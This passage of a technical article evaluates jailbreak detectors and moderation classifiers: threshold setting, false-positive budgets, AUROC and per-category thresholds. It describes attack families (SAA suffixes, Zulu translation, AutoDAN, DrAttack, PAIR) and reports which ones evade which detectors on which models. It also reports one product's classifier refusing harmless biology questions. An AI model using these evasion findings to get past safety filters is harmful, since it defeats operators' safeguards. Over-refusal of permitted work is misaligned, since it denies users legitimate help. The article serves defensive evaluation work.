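- HiddenDetect looks for internal signals linked to refusal.
- The last detector is a linear probe, which the researchers trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

The comparison filter uses only the text and flags prompts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model gives their wording a low probability.

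The experiments used Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, which are small open models from 2023 and 2024. The twelve attack families had between 19 and 500 prompts each. One family translates the request into Zulu, another splits it into innocent-looking parts, and several use a second language model to reword it until it works. The SAA family ("simple adaptive attacks") puts the request in a fixed template and adds a suffix of odd text that an algorithm has tuned to make the model comply. The prompts were taken from published work and not adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably evade detection more often.

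Written out with the data it depends on, the quantile rule for a budget α gives the threshold

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x; R) : x in C },

where C is the threshold-setting data, s is the score and R is the detector's reference data, such as MTK's bank. The realised FPR comes from a separate set of benign prompts, B:

realised FPR = (number of prompts in B with s(x; R) > τ) / (number of prompts in B).

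The TPR for an attack family is the same fraction, taken over that family's prompts. The two formulas separate the choice of C from the choice of R, and papers often treat both choices as incidental. Changing C changes only the threshold, while changing R can change both the threshold and the scores.

### A 5% budget that became 27%

The researchers set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, with a 5% limit on the false-positive rate (FPR). On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat that real users had sent to a chatbot. The table gives the measured FPR.

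| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On Mistral, MTK flagged 136 of the 500 prompts, where the budget allowed 25. Chance could explain some of the excess, because the threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that it would rarely push the realised FPR above about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 figures are higher than that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, the realised FPR was lower than with Dolly prompts. So the main problem was the choice of prompts rather than the sample size.

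MTK and the linear probe exceeded the limit partly because their benign reference data include 300 Dolly prompts. The researchers kept those 300 out of the threshold-setting data, but the other Dolly prompts in that data resemble them and so get lower scores than real users' prompts do, which puts the threshold too low. The perplexity filter has no reference data and also far exceeded the limit, so there must be another cause, presumably that real users' prompts are less tidy than curated instructions.

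The thresholds did no better on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations had false-positive rates above 5%. Removing "benign" WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording, in case some were real attacks, made little difference. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat carried over to the other of the two better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though imperfectly.

### Detection after the threshold is reset

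With new thresholds set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's actual FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the budget. Its average TPR over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. Many of the earlier detections came from thresholds that also flagged a large share of harmless prompts. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral improved, from 3.7% to 9.4%, because its Dolly threshold had been too strict.

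These averages count every family equally, including one with only 19 prompts, and they hide large differences between families. The next table gives MTK's AUROC and its TPR at the reset 5% threshold for five of them.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu translation | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
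| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR (reworded by a model) | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |

On Llama-2, AUROC is slightly higher for SAA than for PAIR, but at the 1% limit MTK catches 11.4% of SAA prompts and 76.8% of PAIR prompts, so AUROC ranks the two families in the wrong order.

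The TPR is worth reporting by attack family because an attacker can choose the family, so the lowest TPR matters more than the average. Somebody who uses SAA against Llama-3 faces a detector that catches one prompt in 500, however well it detects the other eleven families. The TPR measures how many attack prompts the detector recognises, not how much harm it prevents, since many of the prompts would have failed anyway. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that somebody could act on.

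### Two ROC curves with the same area

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.92 on each of two attack families. In family A, every attack gets nearly the same score, and 8% of benign prompts score higher. Its ROC curve stays at a true-positive rate of 0% until the FPR reaches 8%, then jumps to 100%. In family B, 84% of attacks score above every benign prompt, and the other 16% score like benign prompts. Its curve starts at 84% and rises in a straight line to 100% at an FPR of 100%.

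| FPR | TPR for family A | TPR for family B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 84.2% |
| 5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| 7% | 0% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 85.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 92.0% |

The areas are equal because A's advantage at high FPRs makes up for its failure at low ones.

SAA on Llama-2 looks much like family A. MTK's TPR rises from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 false flags out of 500 benign prompts. For SAA on Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, but MTK's TPR was 0.2%. If attack and benign scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, that AUROC would correspond to a TPR of roughly 55% at the FPR MTK realised there.

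The SAA prompts bunch together partly because all 500 make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 more, each with a different request, and MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffixes were tuned only to make the model comply, but they also brought the score below the threshold.

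A low TPR can also come from a detector that ranks the attacks badly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.090, which means it scores an SAA prompt below a benign one about 91% of the time, so no usable threshold would help. For MTK on Llama-2, by contrast, a slightly higher false-positive limit would let the detector catch every attack in the family, but it would also wrongly flag about two more of every hundred harmless prompts.

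The same happens with families other than SAA. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 detector-model combinations had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was left out.

### Changing the reference data instead

An operator might try to close such a gap by adding examples of the missed attack to the reference data. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA, then reset the threshold to the same 5% budget. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts left the TPR for SAA at 0.2%, so the SAA-like content caused the increase.

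That might be a good trade, but on Mistral the same change lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who fixes one weakness has to measure the TPR for every family again.

Even with the test prompts fixed, the TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% when the researchers drew new reference banks at random. The 100% in the table above comes from the random seed that MTK's developers chose for Mistral. Across seeds 0 to 49, which include that one, the median TPR was 30.3%. For three of the four models, the developers' seed had the highest average AUROC of all those tested, and for Llama-2 it had the second highest. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but results from one favourable seed overstate the performance an operator should expect from a fresh installation.

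### What survives a 1% budget

Five false flags per hundred harmless prompts would be too many for most services. The results below are for Llama-2 with the thresholds reset to a 1% false-positive limit, averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% budget | TPR at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
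| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The perplexity filter catches more attacks than MTK at the 1% false-positive limit, even though its AUROC is not far above chance. It catches every SAA prompt, because the suffixes are very improbable text, but misses most attacks written in fluent language. Carlini and colleagues gave an extreme example of this pattern. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUROC barely above 0.5, yet it is a serious threat to the people it identifies.

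Since the filter catches what MTK misses, an operator could run both and refuse if either one flags the prompt. But the two would have to share the 1% false-positive limit, as Anthropic's input and output classifiers share theirs, so each would need a threshold that flags fewer prompts than the one in the table.

The highest detection rate among the four internal detectors was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK caught 17.4% there, despite its higher AUROC (0.962 against 0.938). The researchers warn against using these results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe on three of the models. The 1% false-positive rate is also approximate. MTK's best detection rate, 36.9% on Vicuna, came with an actual false-positive rate of 2.0% (ten false flags in 500), compared with 0.6% (three in 500) on Llama-3. Some of the difference between MTK's results on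 the two models may therefore be due to a difference in threshold.

### How precise a threshold from 200 prompts can be

Two operators who follow the same rule with different samples of benign prompts will get different thresholds, and so different true FPRs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes this point about conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to limit a model's errors. The size of the variation is known exactly. Suppose an operator sorts n benign scores from high to low and puts the threshold just above the k-th highest. If new benign prompts come from the same source and no scores are tied, then

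true FPR ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1),

a standard probability distribution with an average of k / (n + 1). This is the result that *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives for the share of items below the threshold, restated for the share above it.

With 200 benign prompts, a 1% limit allows two false positives, so the operator sets the threshold just above the third-highest score. The true false-positive rate then has a 95% range of about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the detector could wrongly refuse more than three times as many benign prompts as planned.

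| Benign prompts | Budget | Threshold just above | Average true FPR | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 3rd-highest score | 1.5% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11th-highest | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 51st-highest | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 6th-highest | 0.12% | 0.04% to 0.23% |

The average in the first row is above the budget because the rule leaves exactly 1% of the sample above the threshold, and a new prompt has a slightly higher than 1% chance of scoring above it. Conformal prediction corrects for this by setting the threshold just above the k-th highest score, with k chosen so that k / (n + 1) is at most the budget. With 200 prompts, k is 2. The average is then 1.0%, but the range is still about 0.1% to 2.8%, and only more data narrows it. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the spread shrinks with the square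 root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts.

A small error in the threshold can have a large effect on detection. When a threshold is set for a 5% FPR using 1,000 prompts, the true FPR has a 95% range of roughly 4% to 6.5%. MTK's TPR for SAA on Llama-2 jumps at an FPR somewhere between 5.4% and 7.6%, so a different sample of ToxicChat prompts might have put the threshold on the other side of the jump. The failure on Llama-3 is less sensitive to the threshold.

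### Zero false flags in 300 prompts

To test whether a finished detector has a low FPR, a developer runs it on fresh benign prompts and counts the flags. Even if there are none, the true FPR could be above zero. The chance of seeing no flags in n independent prompts is (1 − FPR)^n, which falls to 5% when the FPR is about 3/n, so the upper 95% limit on the FPR is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect. By the same rule, showing an FPR below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts without a flag, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

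Those numbers are minimums. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the 0.1% budget, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 prompts. If it flags one, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 prompts to make the same claim.

Published tests are often much smaller. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 products and models that screen prompts or responses for harm. Its test of ordinary content moderation has 300 benign prompts, and several systems flagged none of them. The reported 95% interval for each of these systems' FPRs extends from zero to 1.3%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, an FPR of 1.3% would mean about 13,000 wrongful flags daily. The benign prompts were also chosen to be unambiguous, so real traffic would probably produce more wrongful flags.

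The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. The benchmark's jailbreak tests include 836 benign prompts that all wrap the same harmless sentence in different jailbreak techniques, so they show how a system reacts to the techniques but not to a range of harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals for this part of the benchmark are too narrow.

A larger calibration sample doesn't help if later traffic differs from that sample. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied DonkeyRail, a guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply when it shares too much text with records the agent has read, since copied text can carry a malicious instruction to the next agent. Xiao set a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. If sampling error were the only source of error, an FPR above 1.6% would be unlikely. When the requests were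 worded differently and the records had a new format, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from another.

### 95% detection at an 82% false-positive rate

In the jailbreak tests of Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but its false-positive rate was 81.9%. GPT-5.4, which the researchers simply asked whether each prompt was harmful, detected 86.4% with a false-positive rate of 12.5%, and GPT-5-mini detected 81.5% with a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

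Lakera Guard ranks first by detection, but GPT-5.4 with random flags added detects more attacks at the same false-positive rate (FPR). Flagging everything that GPT-5.4 flags, plus a random 79% of the rest, would give an FPR of 81.9%, equal to Lakera Guard's, and detection of 97.2%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini are harder to compare because one catches more attacks and the other makes fewer false flags. Each gave only a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to adjust until their rates match. An operator has to decide how many extra false flags an extra detection is worth.

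Lakera Guard's 81.9% FPR was measured mainly on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so it does not estimate how often the detector would flag ordinary users. The researchers label these prompts benign because they are testing for harmful intent. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak template, whatever it contains, would count many of those flags as correct. On the 300 plain benign prompts, Lakera Guard's FPR was 20.3%, which is still much too high for most services. Because the FPR depends so much on the benign prompts, it should be reported with a description of them.

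### A 50% false-positive rate that was really 1.5%

Even with suitable data, a reported operating point can be wrong because of how the software computed it. DonkeyRail's developers published FPRs and TPRs for 21 versions of their classifier at a threshold of 0.5. Xiao rebuilt all 21 and counted the flags directly. For one version, the published FPR was 50.0%, but the rebuilt classifier flagged 23 of 1,500 benign examples, or 1.5%.

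That version is a decision stump, a classifier that only tests whether one measure, here text overlap, is above a cut-off. It can therefore give only two scores. Suppose they are 0.01 and 0.99. Any threshold between them flags exactly the high-scoring items, including 1.5% of the benign ones. A threshold of 0.01 flags everything, for an FPR of 100%. The ROC curve has no point for a threshold of 0.5, so the developers' code interpolated linearly between the points at 0.01 and 0.99, which gave an FPR about halfway between 100% and 1.5%. The true FPR at 0.5 is 1.5%, because lowering the threshold from 0.99 doesn't change the FPR until the threshold reaches 0.01.

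The error made an accurate classifier, which caught 99.7% of the positive examples, look as if it flagged half of all harmless text. The error is much smaller for a classifier that produces many different scores, because the points on the curve lie closer together. For a version that combines three measures of overlap, the published FPR was 2.2% and the correct FPR was 1.9%. The published FPR was wrong for 19 of the 21 versions, and the published TPR was wrong for the other two. To avoid this, a developer can apply the threshold to every item and count how many positive and harmless items it flags.

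### Where AUROC still helps

The interpolation error left DonkeyRail's AUROCs unchanged, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With 200 benign prompts and 500 attacks, AUROC is computed from all 100,000 benign-attack pairs, while the threshold for a 1% false-positive limit depends on two or three benign scores. A researcher with little benign data can therefore often estimate AUROC reasonably well even when the TPR at that limit would be mostly noise.

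AUROC also helps explain why a detector misses a family of attacks. If both the AUROC and the TPR are low, the detector's scores do little to separate those attacks from benign prompts, and the developer needs a different signal or different training data. If only the TPR is low, the attacks score higher than most benign prompts, and the developer should look at the few benign prompts that score higher still. These may be of one kind, such as role-play or computer code, in which case adding more benign examples of that kind to the training data could fix the problem.

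Truncated AUROC averages the TPR only over FPRs up to some low limit. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports it as a compromise between the full area and a single operating point. It is less sensitive than a single operating point to the exact position of the threshold, but it can still hide a jump in TPR within the range it averages over. The logarithmic ROC plot that Carlini and colleagues recommend would show that MTK catches few SAA prompts on Llama-2 at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

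## OpenAI's Moderation API: separate thresholds for each kind of harm

MTK and the other jailbreak detectors give each prompt one score, so an operator sets one threshold. OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that checks text and images for harmful content, returns thirteen scores, one for each category. Six categories are broad: harassment, hate, illicit behaviour, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven are narrower versions of these, such as threatening harassment or sexual content involving minors. An operator can set a separate threshold for each category, but then has to choose thirteen thresholds, and the same users face false flags from all of them.

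### Two violence scores for one film still

For each input, the API returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, uses a single frame from a war film as its example. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which the API flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. No other category scores above 0.003. The overall flag is positive, apparently because one flagged category is enough.

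The two violence scores add up to more than 1 because the API scores each category separately, and a frame can be both violent and graphic.

The guide does not give the thresholds behind the flags. Its example shows only that the threshold for violence is no higher than 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38, so both could be 0.5. Developers can ignore the flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block, partly because a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request.

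Adjusting thresholds can't fix every limitation of the API. Seven of the categories, including sexual content involving minors, cover only text, and OpenAI says that an image sent without text scores 0 in them. If an application streams a response to the user, the scores arrive only once the response is complete, so the application can't use them to stop it partway through, which Anthropic's output classifier can do.

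### AUPRCs from 0.637 to 0.950

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described an early version of the system, which had eight categories. One language model read the text, and eight small networks, called heads, each turned the model's output into a score for one category. The researchers found that the categories interfered with each other less with separate heads than with a single layer that produced all eight scores.

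OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the AUPRC for each of the current thirteen categories. The document is from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the evaluations when it released the model in September 2024. The evaluations used only text, drawn from public sources.

| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower categories | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
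| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

AUPRC depends on how common a category is in the test set, and OpenAI does not give those shares alongside the figures, so the table doesn't show whether threatening harassment is the hardest category to detect or sexual content the easiest. Every narrower category in the table has a lower AUPRC than the broad one it belongs to. Rarity alone would lead us to expect this, since threatening harassment, for example, can't be more common than harassment. Some of the narrower categories may also be harder to detect, but readers can't separate the two effects using the table.

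The figures can change greatly with the test data. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) tested the previous OpenAI model on Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Its AUPRC was 0.230 for sexual content and 0.081 for harassment. The older model and the unfamiliar language must explain some of the gap, but harassment also made up only 0.07% of the texts in the dataset.

An operator choosing a threshold would learn more from the TPR and FPR of the API's own flags, but the document gives neither.

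### Why the thresholds should differ

One reason is that the scores are on different scales in practice, even when they look comparable. LionGuard, which Foo and Khoo built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, shows this unusually clearly. It has a separate small classifier for each of seven categories, each with three published thresholds, one for high recall, one for high precision and a balanced one in between. The current thresholds date from September 2, 2024, according to the history of GovTech's *lionguard-v1* (2024), the page where developers download the model. The thresholds in the table come from that change, *update thresholds*, and the numbers of positive texts come from the paper.

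| Category | Positive texts (of 138,000) | High recall | Balanced | High precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 7,295 | 0.098 | 0.315 | 0.523 |
| Sexual | 695 | −0.234 | 0.044 | 0.277 |
| Hateful | 537 | −0.341 | −0.186 | −0.008 |
| Violent | 153 | −0.505 | −0.343 | −0.343 |
| Public harm | 147 | −0.713 | −0.632 | −0.576 |
| Harassment | 101 | −0.571 | −0.471 | −0.471 |
| Self-harm | 82 | −0.663 | −0.617 | −0.608 |

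The scores can be negative because they are raw outputs, which GovTech marks as not calibrated. A threshold of 0 for every category would be looser than GovTech's loosest setting for toxic content and much stricter than its strictest setting for public harm.

The thresholds mostly fall as positives become rarer, probably because of the training method. A classifier of this kind normally learns to output 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and if nearly every example is negative, nearly every output stays close to −1.

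Base rates are another reason to set a separate threshold for each category. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found sexual content in 1.49% of items and threatening hate speech in 0.03%. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1% in both categories, 92% of the flags for sexual content would be correct, but only 19% of those for threatening hate speech. To reach 92% at the same TPR, threatening hate speech would need an FPR of about 0.002%.

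Then there is the cost of each error, which depends on the application as well as the harm. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its own moderation service gives the example of games: a children's game may need a lower threshold than the default, and a game for adults a higher one. If the scores were accurate probabilities on the operator's own traffic, these costs would be all that mattered. Suppose a miss is w times as bad as a false flag. Flagging an item with probability p of being harmful is then worthwhile if p × w is greater than 1 − p, which gives

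threshold = 1 / (1 + w).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag in a given category, the threshold for that category is 0.2. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. The base rate doesn't change these thresholds because an accurate probability already reflects it.

### Two categories, two curves

Most operators can't rely on that formula and have to read each category's threshold off its precision-recall curve. In an invented example, an operator has labelled 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are sexual and 100 concern self-harm. All the false flags fall on harmless messages.

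| Threshold | Sexual: caught / false flags | Recall | Precision | Self-harm: caught / false flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 620 / 10 | 62% | 98% | 20 / 2 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 800 / 40 | 80% | 95% | 40 / 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 900 / 100 | 90% | 90% | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 950 / 300 | 95% | 76% | 80 / 120 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 980 / 1,200 | 98% | 45% | 92 / 350 | 92% | 21% |

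The system blocks sexual messages automatically, so the operator wants at least 90% of those flags to be correct and chooses the lowest threshold that achieves this, 0.5. When the system flags a message for self-harm, it shows a crisis line number and asks a person to review the message. A false flag does little harm here, so the operator wants to catch at least 90% of cases and chooses the highest threshold that does so, 0.1, even though four in five of those flags are wrong.

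A threshold of 0.5 for both categories would miss 40 of the 100 self-harm messages. A threshold of 0.1 for both would catch 80 more sexual messages but also produce 1,100 more false flags.

The two rules also respond differently when a kind of harm becomes less common. If sexual messages become half as common and nothing else changes, the threshold of 0.5 produces 450 correct flags and still about 100 false ones. Precision falls to 82%, and the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.7 to get back above 90%. If self-harm messages became rarer, the self-harm threshold would still catch 92% of them, but a larger share of the flags sent to reviewers would be false alarms.

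### Thirteen budgets of 0.1%

A user doesn't care which category caused a wrongful refusal. If an operator gives each of OpenAI's thirteen categories a false-positive budget of 0.1% and refuses whatever any of them flags, the total can reach 1.3%. In general,

largest category FPR ≤ total FPR ≤ sum of the category FPRs.

The total equals the sum of the category rates if no harmless item is falsely flagged in more than one category. If errors were independent across categories, the total would still be 1.29%, so it would be much lower than the sum only if many of the same harmless items were falsely flagged in several categories.

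Some false flags in different categories probably overlap. In a sample that Markov and colleagues had enriched with harmful content, the shares of the eight categories add up to 54%, but only about 40% of the items had any harmful label. Those are correct labels, not false flags, but a harmless joke about killing somebody could easily trigger both violence and graphic violence. If every false flag in a narrower category came with one in its broad category, the total for OpenAI's thirteen categories would be at most 0.6%.

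The safe way to hold the total to 0.1% is to divide it by thirteen, which leaves each category a budget of about 0.008%. That allows one false flag per 13,000 benign prompts, so a set of 5,000 is far too small to set the thresholds. The division is also stricter than necessary if the categories overlap. A better method is to count the benign prompts that at least one category flags, then scale all the budgets together until that count meets the limit. If thirteen budgets of 0.1% flag 0.8% of benign prompts in total, the operator might cut each budget to an eighth and count again.

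Equal shares are simple but rarely best. In the example above, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 produce up to 450 false flags. If the operator can tolerate only 400, three pairs of thresholds from the table are worth considering.

| Sexual threshold | Self-harm threshold | False flags, at most | Sexual caught | Self-harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 390 | 800 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 220 | 900 | 80 |
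| 0.3 | 0.5 | 340 | 950 | 60 |

Moving from the second pair to the first catches 12 more self-harm messages but misses 100 more sexual ones. That is worthwhile if missing a self-harm message is more than about eight times as bad as missing a sexual one. If it is less than 2.5 times as bad, the third pair is best. Any division of the budget involves a judgment like this, including an equal split, though an operator who chooses an equal split probably doesn't realize it.

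An operator can also reduce wrongful refusals by ignoring some categories. A horror fiction site that acts on the overall flag will refuse stories for being violent. If it acts only on the flags for hate and sexual content involving minors, false flags for violence won't cause any refusals.

### Categories with a dozen known cases

Benign examples are plentiful, so an operator can set a threshold that meets the false-positive budget even for the rarest category. Measuring how much of the harmful content that threshold catches is much harder, because examples of it are rare.

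Foo and Khoo held back 15% of their texts for testing, which would include about 12 of the dataset's 82 self-harm texts. A threshold that catches 10 of those 12 has a measured TPR of 83%, but its 95% confidence interval is 52% to 98%. For toxic content, with nearly 1,100 test texts, the same TPR would have an interval of about 81% to 85%.

LionGuard seems to have this problem. Its balanced and high-precision thresholds are identical for harassment and violence, and differ by 0.009 for self-harm. One likely explanation is that a curve drawn from 15 or 20 positives has so few steps that the same score is best by both standards. Precision will also be lower in live use than in testing, because half of the dataset came from threads that Foo and Khoo picked for being controversial or offensive.

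Collecting more cases at random is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold catches at least 95% of a category, an operator needs 59 positives, and the threshold must catch all of them. At the rates that Markov and colleagues measured, finding that many means labelling about 4,000 random items for sexual content and nearly 200,000 for hate speech with threats. The measured rate for hate speech with threats, 0.03%, is also uncertain, because it probably represents two items among the roughly 6,000 that the researchers drew at random over three rounds.

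OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. Besides random items, they picked some that scored above a threshold in a category and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. This raised the share of threatening hate speech from 0.03% to 0.67%. Active learning is good for collecting training data but risky for measuring a TPR, because harmful items that the model scores near 0 appear only among the random items. A threshold tested on the whole collection will seem to catch a larger share of harmful content than it does, unless the operator gives the random items more weight to make up for how few they are.

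The researchers also had GPT-3 write examples of self-harm content because they found hardly any public data on it. Synthetic text can provide the first examples for a category, but it does not replace real cases. A model trained on public data had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, apparently aimed mostly at hate speech, raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled items from real traffic raised it to 0.621. If synthetic examples differ that much from real ones, a threshold set using synthetic examples could be badly wrong.

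Microsoft suggests that customers start an evaluation with 50 items per category. That is enough to reveal a very poor threshold, but even if all 50 items were benign and none was flagged, the true false positive rate could be as high as 6%.

### Probability or severity

Google and Microsoft also let developers choose a threshold for each category, but only from a short list of levels, and the two companies' levels measure different things.

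The Gemini API has five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a developer can block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low. These thresholds don't account for severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the second sentence worse. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but separate protections against harms such as child endangerment are always on.

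The same company's cloud platform instead gives each of four categories two scores, one for probability and one for severity. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives an example of a blocked response with a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content, which counts as high, and a severity score of 0.43, which counts as medium. By default, the API blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level, while the platform's web console uses only the probability score. So at the medium setting, the API blocks everything the console blocks and possibly more.

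An either-or rule is a crude way to combine probability and severity. Severity affects how bad a miss would be, which is the w in the formula above, so a very severe harm should lower the probability at which the system blocks. Under Google's rule, a severe enough harm gets a response blocked even if the response is almost certainly harmless.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety uses severity alone, rating text from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. Developers can also request a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the default threshold is medium in all four categories for both prompts and responses. When customers see too many errors, Microsoft advises them to try different severity thresholds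 for different categories.

Anybody who does so should read the settings carefully, because Microsoft's guide to Foundry's severity levels contradicts itself. Microsoft says the "low" threshold flags everything of low severity or worse and "high" flags only the most severe content, which makes "low" the most restrictive setting. But the same guide labels "low" the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive.

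Severity levels rate how harmful a text would be to show, but an operator sometimes also wants to find people who need help. Among Microsoft's examples for self-harm, "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair" is at level 2, and a message from a grieving person who has thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is at level 3. The shorter scale merges these levels, so no threshold on it can flag the grieving person's message without also flagging the sentence about Oedipus. The default medium threshold lets both through. OpenAI has a separate category for people who express an intention to harm themselves, so an operator can set a low threshold for them and a higher one for graphic descriptions.

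With only a few levels, an operator can't aim for a particular false-positive rate either. If the medium setting flags 0.05% of harmless messages and the low setting flags 2%, an operator who wants a rate of 0.1% has no setting for it. OpenAI's continuous scores avoid this problem if the developer has the data to set a threshold.

### Refusals by subject in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 also vary by subject. But neither the share of sessions flagged at launch nor the later comparison with other Claude models gives a false-positive rate for any one subject. The launch figure includes correct interventions as well as mistakes (The Hacker News, 2026).

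An outside tester, seconds0, measured false positives by subject. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, or 36%. It blocked all the high-school biology questions, 73% of those in virology and none in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The 36% depends mainly on how many biology questions the tester included. The figures by subject are more informative, although each must be based on a small number of questions. School biology did worse than virology, which is strange because dangerous questions are presumably more common in virology. A threshold set for each subject on its own benign questions would have exposed this. seconds0 warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, as it has since done for biology.

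### When the model behind the scores changes

OpenAI similarly warns developers in its guide that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", because it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the Moderation API. A threshold of 0.3 that flags 0.1% of harmless messages with one model might flag 0.5% with the next, even if the next model is better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

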